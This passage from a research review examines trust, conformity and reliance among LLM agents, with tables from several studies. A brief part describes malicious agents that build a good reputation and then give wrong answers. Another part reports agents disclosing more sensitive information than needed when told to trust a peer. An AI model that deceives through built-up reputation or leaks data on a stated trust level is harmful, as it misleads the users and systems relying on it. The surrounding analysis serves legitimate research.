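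| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro (programming), tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions (labeling emotions), exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |

MiniRep showed a large gain only in mathematics, where its advantage was about the same with attackers (7.6 points) as without them (7.5 points). This suggests that it mostly got better at picking good answers, perhaps thanks to the model that checks them, rather than at catching agents that abused their reputation. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems and did not isolate the effect of the reputation records.

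In some of the attacks, malicious agents exploited those records by answering honestly until they had built a good reputation, then giving wrong answers. In eight such tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best other method five times, tied twice and lost once. Its wins were by one to three tasks out of 100.

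## Does a label or a stated trust level change what a model accepts?

Labels change models' answers even when the labels carry no information about who is right. In one experiment, models in "Group Blue" were about four times as likely to adopt a wrong answer from Blue peers as from Green ones. Expert labels and safety credentials also have large effects. When a label conflicts with a track record, the track record usually has more influence, at least in recent models, but researchers have tested this only in limited ways.

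### Blue peers and Green peers

*LLMs Trust Their Own* covers 12 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 and nine multiple-choice tasks, ranging from a text version of Asch's line task to science exams and logic puzzles. Each model first answers a question alone, and only questions it gets right count. In a fresh prompt, it then sees the same question with answers from seven scripted peers, who all choose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model adopts that option.

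The rate was 13.3% with unlabeled peers. The experimenters then added a sentence about groups to the system prompt and a group label beside each peer's answer.

| Labels | Peers share the model's label | Peers have the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human participant | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The color labels are the most revealing because a group's color has no bearing on a chemistry question, so weighing evidence can't explain a 12-point gap. Swapping the two colors barely changed the results.

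It is safer to compare the two columns with each other than with the unlabeled rate of 13.3%, because the unlabeled prompt also lacks the sentence about groups. Merely mentioning groups seems to affect one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed in 40.8% of unlabeled trials and less often under every label, including those it shared with its peers.

People also conform more to their own group than to another, and the difference is larger than in the models. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, people conformed 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, 8% when it belonged to another, and 32% when there were no groups. The models averaged 16.7% with their own group, 7.6% with another, and 13.3% without groups.

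Telling models to reason before answering removed most of the effect, leaving average rates of 8.1% with a shared label and 5.6% without one. Because every unanimous majority in the study was wrong, we can't tell whether a shared label also makes models more likely to accept correct answers.

A model can also favor an answer because it is labeled as the model's own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers, so that a peer's response appeared as the subject model's own earlier response and vice versa. The swap multiplied the odds that the model favored the answer now labeled as its own by about 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Moving a response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. All the agents were copies of the same model, so authorship was no reason to prefer either answer.

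### Conformity or a lucky guess?

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, conformity depended heavily on whether the model could do the task. The study used nine tasks, and each model tended to conform more on those that the other eleven models found harder. In 14 of the 108 model-task pairs, the conformity rate was above 32%, the rate Asch reported for people in 1951. The models' median accuracy when answering alone was 48.5% in those 14 pairs and 69.0% in the rest.

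As in BenchForm, lucky guesses could explain much of this, even though the conformity rate counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. If a model answers four-option questions either from knowledge or by guessing at random, and its accuracy is 48.5%, about 35% of its correct answers are luck. If it changed all of these answers when seven peers disagreed, and no others, its conformity rate would be 35%, higher than Asch's figure for people. At 69% accuracy, the rate would be 15%, close to the average that the experimenters found. This calculation is only a rough guide because real models also have partial knowledge.

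Comparing models with people is difficult because Asch's subjects almost never misjudged the lines when they were alone, whereas models with up to 4 billion parameters solved only 48% of the three-option text version. The six models that solved at least 70% of questions on average had a conformity rate of 10.4%, which is a fairer figure to compare with Asch's.

The experimenters conclude that larger models conform less because they solve more of the tasks. Model size was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.95), but the correlation between average accuracy and conformity was weaker (−0.45) and, with only 12 models, could be due to chance. It was stronger when the models reasoned before answering (−0.66). The evidence that difficulty affects conformity is therefore stronger when comparing tasks than when comparing models.

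### A correct ally can backfire

In some trials, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. Unlike the partner in Asch's experiments, this unlabeled ally did not reduce conformity on average. The conformity rate was 14.1% with an ally and 13.3% without one. With an ally, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller models conformed more.

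Models conformed less when they had more allies, but for smaller models most of the drop came only when allies outnumbered the peers giving the wrong answer. For models with up to 4 billion parameters, conformity was 27.8% with no allies, 25.2% with two and 3.5% with four. The largest models' rate fell steadily, from 7.1% with no allies to 1.3% with three.

Labels changed what an ally did. These are the average rates across the three kinds of label:

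| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally with the model's label | Ally with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model's label | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Has the other label | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Adding an ally from the other group that gave the correct answer made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group. If the models had ignored the ally, the rate would have stayed at 16.7%, so they seem to have treated its support for the correct answer as a reason against that answer. The ally had only a label, with no record of errors to justify this. Alternatively, a mixed list of peers may draw attention to the labels, so that they affect the model's response to every peer. When models reasoned first, the increase disappeared except for a small one with the color labels.

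### Credentials, experts and roles

Credentials had a larger effect than group membership. In another experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the prompt described peers either as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems, or as systems without that status. When the prompt omitted the subject model's own status, models adopted a wrong answer from credentialed peers in 19.6% of trials and from uncredentialed peers in 6.2%. When it described the subject model as credentialed too, the rate with credentialed peers rose to 23.5%. Adding an uncredentialed ally that gave the correct answer raised the rate further, to 35.8%.

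A safety audit is weak evidence that a system knows chemistry, so the increase is hard to justify. The lower rate for uncredentialed peers is easier to defend, because an "unaligned" system might deliberately mislead the model.

Expertise is more relevant to whether an answer is right. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions with a short note. The note said that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right about half the time. The table shows how often models agreed with a group of nine that was wrong.

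| Dataset | Models' error rate alone | Nine language models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA (reasoning with several steps) | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Bajaj and Tiganj call these rates "harmful conformity", but the rates include questions that a model would have got wrong alone. On BoolQ, a model that ignored the note would still have matched the wrong answer about 11% of the time, so other language models added only about 5 points and experts about 25. Repetition can't explain the difference between experts and other language models, because the prompt stated the answer once regardless of who gave it.

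A second experiment put one human and one language model on opposite sides. On BoolQ, the subject model changed its original answer about 13% of the time when an expert contradicted it and the other model supported it, but only about 1% of the time when the other model contradicted it and the expert supported it. With a friend in place of the expert, the subject model changed its answer about 3% of the time when the friend contradicted it and about 5% when the other model did, so the other model had slightly more influence than the friend.

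Giving experts more weight is reasonable, and the model couldn't learn from a single prompt that these experts were right only half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far nine wrong sources moved the log-odds of the answer. The shift was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for language models and 2.31 for friends. Under the two-option rule, nine independent sources should produce these shifts if each is right 71%, 60% or 56% of the time, respectively. None of these accuracies is unreasonably high. The larger assumption is that the nine experts reached their answers independently, which wasn't stated in the note.

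When peers are live models, a role can also change the behavior of the agent that holds it. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 agents three kinds of authority in 12-turn conversations: legitimate (from a formal position), referent (from others' admiration) and expert (from knowledge). Agents with expert or referent roles influenced the others more than agents with legitimate authority did. The main reason was that agents in authoritative roles held to their views while ordinary agents were flexible. The roles had no such effect when their holders gave neutral responses. A test with scripted peers can't detect this change in behavior, because the script stays the same whatever role the prompt assigns.

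### A trust level between 0 and 1

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) set one agent's trust in another at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The first agent held sensitive information, and the second needed its help with a task that required only part of that information or a summary of it. The researchers measured how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 invented situations, with models from four families.

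Higher trust led to more over-disclosure in every model family. In one software framework, raising the trust level from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average rate from 5% to 41% for GPT and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B. The rate at a given trust level also depended on the framework. DeepSeek's rate rose from 12% to 50% in this framework but from 38% to 56% in another.

This is weak evidence about how models form trust. Preset rules made the first agent less strict and its answers more detailed as the trust number increased, so more disclosure was likely by design. The second agent had no track record to justify any of the three levels. Xu and colleagues also report that trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. However, the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-disclosure rates, so they aren't separate evidence of a benefit.

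### Instruction or evidence?

A stated trust level can be an instruction, evidence or both. "Give this agent whatever it asks for" is an instruction, and a developer may want a model to follow it regardless of the agent's record. "This agent is right 90% of the time" is a claim, and how much weight it deserves depends on who makes it. A trust level of 0.9 could be read either way, so a model that accepts more answers from a peer with a high stated level may be obeying the prompt or drawing a sensible conclusion from it.

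Experimenters could test whether a model uses the label, the record, or both by making the stated trust level disagree with the peer's actual record. Suppose a model treats a stated reliability as evidence worth ten earlier rounds. A stated 90% then corresponds to a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, and a stated 50% to one with parameters 5 and 5. The table shows how reliable the peer should seem in each case, with a uniform prior for the model that uses only the record. In the last column, the peer has the same accuracy over 40 rounds.

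| Stated reliability | Record over 10 rounds | Label only | Record only | Both, 10 rounds | Both, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 right | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 5 right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 9 right | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 5 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the label and the record agree, all three kinds of model behave almost alike, so these trials do little to distinguish them. When they disagree, the length of the record matters most. A model that treats the label as evidence should rely on it less as the record grows, while a model that treats it as an order should not. No single weight for the label is correct, because treating a stated reliability as equivalent to ten rounds of evidence is only one reasonable guess.

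Experimenters should also vary who states the trust level. A model that uses stated reliability as evidence should give less weight to a peer's description of itself than to the operator's measurement. Experimenters could also present the same trust level as a claim in some trials and as an instruction in others. If a model kept following a peer with a poor record only when instructed to trust it, that would indicate obedience, which may be what the developer wants, whereas doing so after a claim would mean it was neglecting the record.

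### When labels meet records

No study appears to have run this design in full, but two have run parts of it. Batra and colleagues described a peer either as a tenured professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They showed the subject model its own earlier response and an opposing one from this peer, then measured the odds it placed on the peer's answer relative to its own.

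| Model | Effect of a strong record instead of a poor one | Effect of a professor instead of an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Odds × 1.8 | Odds × 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Odds × 2.4 | Odds × 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Odds × 6.7 | Odds × 2.2 |

The record mattered more than the title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A simple test on Qwen's internal activations could usually distinguish professors from ordinary people, even though the title barely affected Qwen's answer.

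The effect of the record looks modest for two of the models. If "strong" meant right 80% of the time and "poor" meant 40%, the odds that the peer's answer to a four-option question is right should change by a factor of 6. A smaller effect would be reasonable if the model could check the peer's argument itself. The record was only a phrase in the prompt, with no earlier answers to support it, so the experiment compares two kinds of label, and the more relevant one had the greater influence.

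In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One predictor had been right nine times and the other five. The models then had to bet on which would do better on the next case. Under a uniform prior, there is a 97% chance that the predictor with nine correct answers is more reliable, so the label should rarely decide the bet.

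For the older models, it often did. The regression that Bo and colleagues report implies roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor:

| Models | The algorithm has the better record | The human expert has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model in each family | 78% | 31% |
| Larger model in each family | 97% | 68% |

The smaller models usually bet on the algorithm even when its record was no better than chance. Yet when asked for trust ratings without seeing a record, all eight models rated human experts higher than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. As with Buyl and colleagues' questionnaires, the models' answers about trust predicted their behavior poorly.

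In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. These models chose the better predictor more often than the earlier ones, and their remaining preference for algorithms was small and borderline statistically significant. The label now seems to have little influence when newer models make a simple choice between two visible records. The bets didn't test whether a model would use the same records when deciding whether to give up its own answer, or whether it would keep trusting a peer after ten visible failures because the prompt told it to.

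## Can trust be measured by what an agent pays?

What an agent pays can measure trust up to a point. When an agent pays for fewer checks on a teammate, that is better evidence of trust than the agent's own statement. By this measure, four of the six models that Chen tested in 2026 came to trust a reliable teammate. But a model can have other reasons to stop checking, and measures of trust that look equally sensible often give different results.

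### The trust game

Economists usually measure trust with a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. One player, the trustor, has $10 and can send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The amount he sends measures his trust. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as she likes. If the trustor sends $6, the trustee receives $18. Returning $9 would leave the trustor with $13, and returning nothing would leave him with $4.

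EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that the players had no reason to protect a reputation, because they played only once and stayed anonymous. A selfish trustee would keep everything, so a trustor who expected selfishness would send nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021).

Trustors may also send money out of generosity. They lost money on average in the first experiment and in many later ones, as Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. To separate generosity from trust, economists use the dictator game, which is identical except that the trustee can't return anything. In one human study, people sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so they would have sent more than half of the trust game money without expecting a return.

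*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on both games. GPT-4, playing 53 invented characters, sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that GPT-4 expects its partner to reciprocate. But GPT-4 gave about nine-tenths as much in the dictator game, so the amount it sent in the trust game is very weak evidence of trust.

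They also compared pairs of GPT-4 agents with pairs of people in repeated play. In most of the 16 agent pairs, as is common in people, trustees returned more than trustors had sent, the returned share was stable, and the amounts rarely fluctuated. Two agents that ignored each other and made the same generous moves every round would also fit all three patterns. Testing whether a model's trust depends on its partner's record requires a partner that sometimes fails to reciprocate.

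### The escape room

Chen's survival game is an escape room for four agents. A, B and C are copies of the subject model, and D is the scripted teammate. Each starts with four coins and one simple arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers form the password that opens the door. Each agent has the answer to its own puzzle. For the others, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

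In each round, a surviving agent can pass, check a puzzle or volunteer a password. Checking costs one coin and lets the agent solve another agent's puzzle. If its answer matches the existing one, the agent is listed as an endorser of that answer. Otherwise, its answer is listed beside the first as a rival. An agent that volunteers a password must choose which endorsed answer to use for each puzzle.

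A correct password lets every surviving agent escape, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape score one point for each coin they have left, and dead agents score zero.

Suppose A is ready to volunteer but hasn't checked D's answer. If it uses the answer and D is wrong, A dies. If it checks first, it loses a coin and a round. Checking all three teammates' puzzles would take three of its four coins and three rounds, and if nobody else volunteered in that time, only one of the four agents would still be alive. An agent that checks therefore gives up much more than a coin.

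The volunteer takes all the risk of a wrong password and gets no extra reward, so an agent might pass and hope that a teammate will volunteer. That agent has no need to check anything, so it would look trusting if we counted only its checks. We also need to know whether agents act on answers they haven't checked.

### Why compare a model with itself?

Some models check more than others before they know anything about their teammates. Without memory of earlier games, the three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.86 checks per game in total, and the three copies of GPT-5.1 made 2.80. If both models made 2.80 checks after several games with a reliable D, Opus would have cut its checking by 42% and GPT-5.1 wouldn't have changed. Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which separates the effect of memory from the model's general caution.

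A model with memory can learn more than D's reliability, though. After a few games, it may also know that the puzzles are easy, that waiting is deadly and that the other copies of itself make few mistakes. Opus's results suggest that it learned at least some of this. Its three copies could together check D's puzzle at most three times per game (assuming that none paid twice for the same puzzle), so without memory, at least 1.86 of their 4.86 checks were on one another's puzzles. With memory and a reliable D, those checks fell to about 1.17.

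A third version of the model could help. It would be given the record of earlier games with a different teammate and then be paired with D for the first time. Any difference between this version and the one given the record of games with D would be due to D's record.

The models' memory is also a running summary, not a full transcript. If the summary leaves out who was right, even a model that is good at weighing track records can't use them. A line such as "D is unreliable" could instead give D's past mistakes too much weight by staying in the summary long after D has improved.

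### How trust formed

When D was always right, Opus's checks fell from 4.86 to 1.33 per game and GPT-5.1's fell from 2.80 to 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked much less than their memoryless versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and neither it nor GPT-5.4 mini showed a statistically reliable drop.

These results come from only five runs per model. Each game affects the memory that agents carry into the next, so games within a run aren't independent, and Chen treats each run as one unit of analysis. The 95% confidence intervals for the four large drops exclude zero. Intervals based on so few runs tend to be too narrow, but a fall of 73% or 85% is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is much less informative about smaller differences, such as whether GPT-5.1 learned to trust D more than Opus did.

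### What happened when D was wrong?

In other runs, D gave wrong answers in one to three of 11 games, and the agents had to discover these errors for themselves.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded by using more of their checks on D's puzzle. Chen describes Opus and Sonnet as more cautious toward the whole team. This broader caution can be reasonable, because a volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part. If nobody had checked the other answers, any of them could have been wrong.

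Chen gives the number of checks per game for each of the two Claude models and the share that went to D's puzzle. Multiplying these figures gives the approximate number of checks on D, and the remaining checks were on the other agents. The averages include only games in which D was right.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: on D | Opus: on others | Sonnet: on D | Sonnet: on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
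| None | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Opus became more cautious toward everyone after a single failure in game 1, but when D failed two or three times at the start, all of Opus's extra checks were on D's puzzle. Sonnet's averages barely changed after a single failure. After two failures at the start, it checked D more and its other teammates less, without making more checks overall. The description of a model that suspects the whole team therefore fits only some of the schedules. Each schedule had about ten runs, too few to be sure of these patterns.

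In most of the schedules, D first fails in game 1, before the agents have any reason to trust it, so these runs test how a bad start affects the growth of trust rather than whether existing trust breaks. The clearest test of the latter is the run with failures in games 4 and 5, since D had been right three times by then. In that run, both models checked D and the other agents more than they did when D was always right. The increase after the failures is probably larger than the table shows, because the averages include the three games before them.

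Memory still reduced checking after a single failure. Opus made 2.11 checks per game after a failure in game 1, compared with 1.33 with a perfect D and 4.86 without memory. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet also checked much less than they did without memory.

### Do failures close together do more damage?

Chen concludes that two failures in a row keep models suspicious for longer than two failures spread apart. Sonnet's results fit this well. It made more than twice as many checks on D when the failures were in games 1 and 2, or 4 and 5, as when they were in games 1 and 5. Opus's results fit only partly, since failures in games 4 and 5 led to slightly fewer checks on D than failures in games 1 and 5.

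Simply counting D's right and wrong answers wouldn't justify a large difference. With a uniform prior, D's estimated reliability before each game it got right averages 0.58 if it failed games 1 and 2, and 0.61 if it failed games 1 and 5. The two estimates are identical from game 6 onward.

Two failures in a row might suggest that D is broken, not just unlucky, which would justify more suspicion for a while. But a model that expects D's reliability to change should also give recent games more weight, so by the last few games, a failure in game 5 should reduce its trust more than one in game 2. Sonnet's stronger reaction to the early failures is hard to explain this way, although it may have detected some of D's errors and missed others.

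### Did trust pay?

Chen reports that models which formed trust checked less, decided faster and earned more. The last four columns here cover only runs in which D sometimes failed, and the average score weights the five failure schedules equally.

| Model | Score, D always right | Score, D sometimes wrong | Checks per game | Volunteers per game | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.90 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 84% |
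| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.64 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.64 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.29 | 2.91 | 1.48 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 2.18 | 3.31 | 1.52 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 | 5.61 | 0.86 | 44% |

GPT-5.1 checked least, volunteered most and had the highest score on every schedule. It wasn't just letting its teammates take the risks. Its agents survived about as often as the Claude agents did, so its lead over them comes almost entirely from the coins it saved by checking less.

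Flash did badly for two reasons. Its agents spent an average of 1.87 coins each on checks, which would have left them with 2.13 if everyone had survived. More than half of its agents also died, and 99% of those deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

Chen takes Flash as a warning against requiring agents to check one another as much as possible. But in this game, an agent can't check and volunteer in the same round, and someone dies in any round without a volunteer. Heavy checking would look much safer if agents had time to check before anyone died, or if a wrong password killed the whole team. Chen tested only one set of payoffs and acknowledges that the findings about payoffs are specific to it. It is a separate question whether the models checked as much as they should have under those payoffs.

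GPT-5.4 mini is an exception to the link between trust and payoffs. It showed little or no trust formation, yet it scored higher than both Claude models when D was always right. Its three agents finished with an average of 3.44 of their four coins, so they made at most about 1.7 checks per game in total, fewer than Sonnet's 2.20. It seems to have checked fairly little even without memory, so its checking had less room to fall. Comparing a model with a version of itself without memory measures how much its trust grows with experience, so a model that trusts its teammates from the start can score low on this measure.

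High trust also didn't guarantee good results once D started to fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was perfect, almost as much as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D was wrong in games 1 and 2. Sonnet's score fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

### Do different measures of trust agree?

What people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) found in *Measuring Trust* that standard survey questions about trust predicted how trustworthy people were much better than how much they trusted others. Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) reproduced this result in another paper called *Measuring trust*, though Buyl and colleagues note that studies of the question have reached different conclusions.

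Buyl and colleagues made a similar comparison with three older language models. They tried 24 ways of building trust, including live small talk, prewritten friendly conversations and system prompts that described a relationship. After each, they measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire:** 18 questions, divided into scales for dependability, faith and predictability. A typical faith question asks whether the model feels secure in new situations because its partner will never let it down.
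- **Investment:** 36 prompts asking how much money the model would give its partner or put into a joint project, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- **Persuasion:** the share of answers that the model changed after its partner argued against them. One set of questions, ConflictingQA, covers contentious yes-or-no topics, and the other compares politicians.

They then ranked the 24 variants by how much each one raised each score, averaged over the three models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the variants in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed. These are the correlations between the questionnaire and the two kinds of behavior:

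| Questionnaire scale | Invest, $10 | Invest, $1,000 | Invest, $100,000 | ConflictingQA | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Fourteen of the 15 correlations are negative, so the questionnaire can't substitute for measuring either kind of behavior. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which negotiating agents privately rate their trust in one another. But the evidence for a real negative relationship is weak. With 24 variants, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only two are, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons.

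The two kinds of behavior, investment and persuasion, didn't agree with each other either, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.04. Measures of the same kind agreed better, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.52 among the investment budgets, 0.34 to 0.64 among the questionnaire scales, and 0.88 between the two persuasion tasks.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the trust-building methods. This table shows the average published change, in percentage points, across the variants of each method.

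| Method | Faith | Investment, $1,000 | Persuasion, ConflictingQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live small talk | +10.5 | −2.9 | +17.1 |
| Prewritten conversation | +8.8 | +4.5 | +13.0 |
| System prompt | +3.3 | +10.0 | +11.9 |
| System prompt and small talk | +10.0 | −0.2 | +21.0 |

Small talk led models to report more trust in their partner but not to give it more money, while a system prompt describing a relationship led them to give more money but not to report more trust. The correlation of −0.54 between reported trust and money given therefore doesn't show that a model becomes less willing to invest as its trust grows. Among variants of the same method, the correlation was weaker, between about −0.5 and zero, though these groups are very small.

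Like the amount sent in the trust game, the investment score can reflect motives other than trust. Of the 12 templates that Buyl and colleagues used, one asks the model for money and another asks it to divide a sum with its partner. Both measure generosity. In two more, the players put money into a project that doubles or quintuples the total and splits it equally. Each dollar a model invests returns $1 or $2.50 to it whatever its partner does, so investing everything requires no trust. The money in all 12 is imaginary, and the model never finds out what its partner returned.

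The persuasion results are more worrying in practice, because small talk on unrelated topics made the models change more of their answers even though the partner's arguments stayed the same. Still, a higher persuasion rate isn't necessarily a mistake, since many of the questions have good arguments on both sides. None of the 24 variants gave the partner a track record that the model could check, so the experiment can't show which of the three measures would best reflect a partner's reliability.

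## How close do models come to the best reliance decisions?

Some models come very close to the best reliance decisions when a task states all the odds and costs. Chu and Huang calculated the best action at every step of 324 short tasks and tested seven models. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of tasks, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%. A common mistake was paying for more checking or protection than the situation called for.

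The benchmarks in this section test calibrated reliance, which means relying on, checking or overruling a partner as the evidence and payoffs warrant. Chen's escape room showed how a model's checking changed with experience, but not how much it should have checked. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides a stricter standard, defining the appropriate level of reliance on AI advice as the level that maximizes the expected payoff.

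### The scenarios

Each scenario is a text task with three decisions in a row. Depending on the scenario, the model can delegate a job to a partner, or pay to check the partner, help it improve, or take over the job. The prompt states how likely the partner is to be good, how often good and weak partners succeed, and what every action and failure costs. After each decision, the model sees only the feedback that its action would produce.

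Chu and Huang built the scenarios from 74 blueprints, which fix the available actions and how the partners' contributions combine. The blueprints cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as resolving conflicting advice or responding to alarms. They are less varied than they appear, because they fall into only 31 groups when compared by how their outcomes rank in cost. In 47 of the 324 scenarios, the best fixed sequence of actions does as well as any strategy that reacts to feedback, so a model can get a perfect score there without learning anything about its partner.

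### Calculating the best action

In one scenario, the model needs three jobs done. The first and last are of type X, and the second is of type Y. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time, and a 30% chance of being weak, which means it succeeds 30% of the time. Delegating to the partner is free, but a failure costs 4 on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the last. A backup guarantees success and costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 on the three jobs, respectively, but using it provides no evidence about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software update resets the partner's ability at X, making it good or weak with equal probability.

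The calculation starts from the last job. If the partner succeeded at the first job, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is good at X from 0.70 to 0.875, and the possible update lowers this to 0.725. It would then succeed at the last job 73.5% of the time, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup's 3.5. The backup is better in the other two cases. If the partner failed at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88. If the model used the backup for the first job, it learned nothing about the partner, and delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.94.

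| First action | First job | Second job | Last job | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 6.63 |
| Backup | 1.80 | 2.24 | 3.50 | 7.54 |

Delegating the first job is better by 0.91. It saves 0.68 on that job, and the other 0.23 comes from what the result reveals about the partner.

The same method works for any scenario. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action, and *o* the feedback that may follow. Then:

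Q(h, a) = expected immediate cost of a + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = the lowest Q(h, a) of any available action

An action's total cost is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the model makes the best choices from then on. After the last decision, V is zero.

The regret of an action is Q(h, a) − V(h), the expected cost the model could have avoided. Using the backup for the first job has a regret of 0.91. Chu and Huang count an action as correct only if its regret is zero. They judge each decision from the history the model actually reached, so an early mistake doesn't make later decisions wrong.

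### When is a check worth paying for?

The value of information is how much evidence is expected to reduce later losses. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. However much a model learns from evidence, the evidence has no value if the model would make the same decision whatever the evidence was.

Suppose the model in the example could watch the partner do a practice X job just before the last job. If the partner had succeeded at the first job, this would be worth 0.78, because the model would switch to the backup after a failed practice job. If the partner had failed at the first job, watching would be worth nothing, because the backup would be the better choice even after a successful practice job, which would raise the partner's estimated chance of succeeding at the last job from 51% to 67%.

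In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples. The test lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it raises the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought the test, a clear but small mistake that adds about 2.5% to the total.

### Results for seven models

The first column of this table gives the share of correct decisions among those each model reached. The other columns count particular choices in subsets of the scenarios.

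| Model | Decisions correct | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Skipped a useful test (of 42) | Paid more at first to learn (of 15) | Helped the wrong partner (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91.3% | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90.9% | 13 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 29 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
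| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.9% | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 21 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Sol made only ten errors in 972 decisions, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model.

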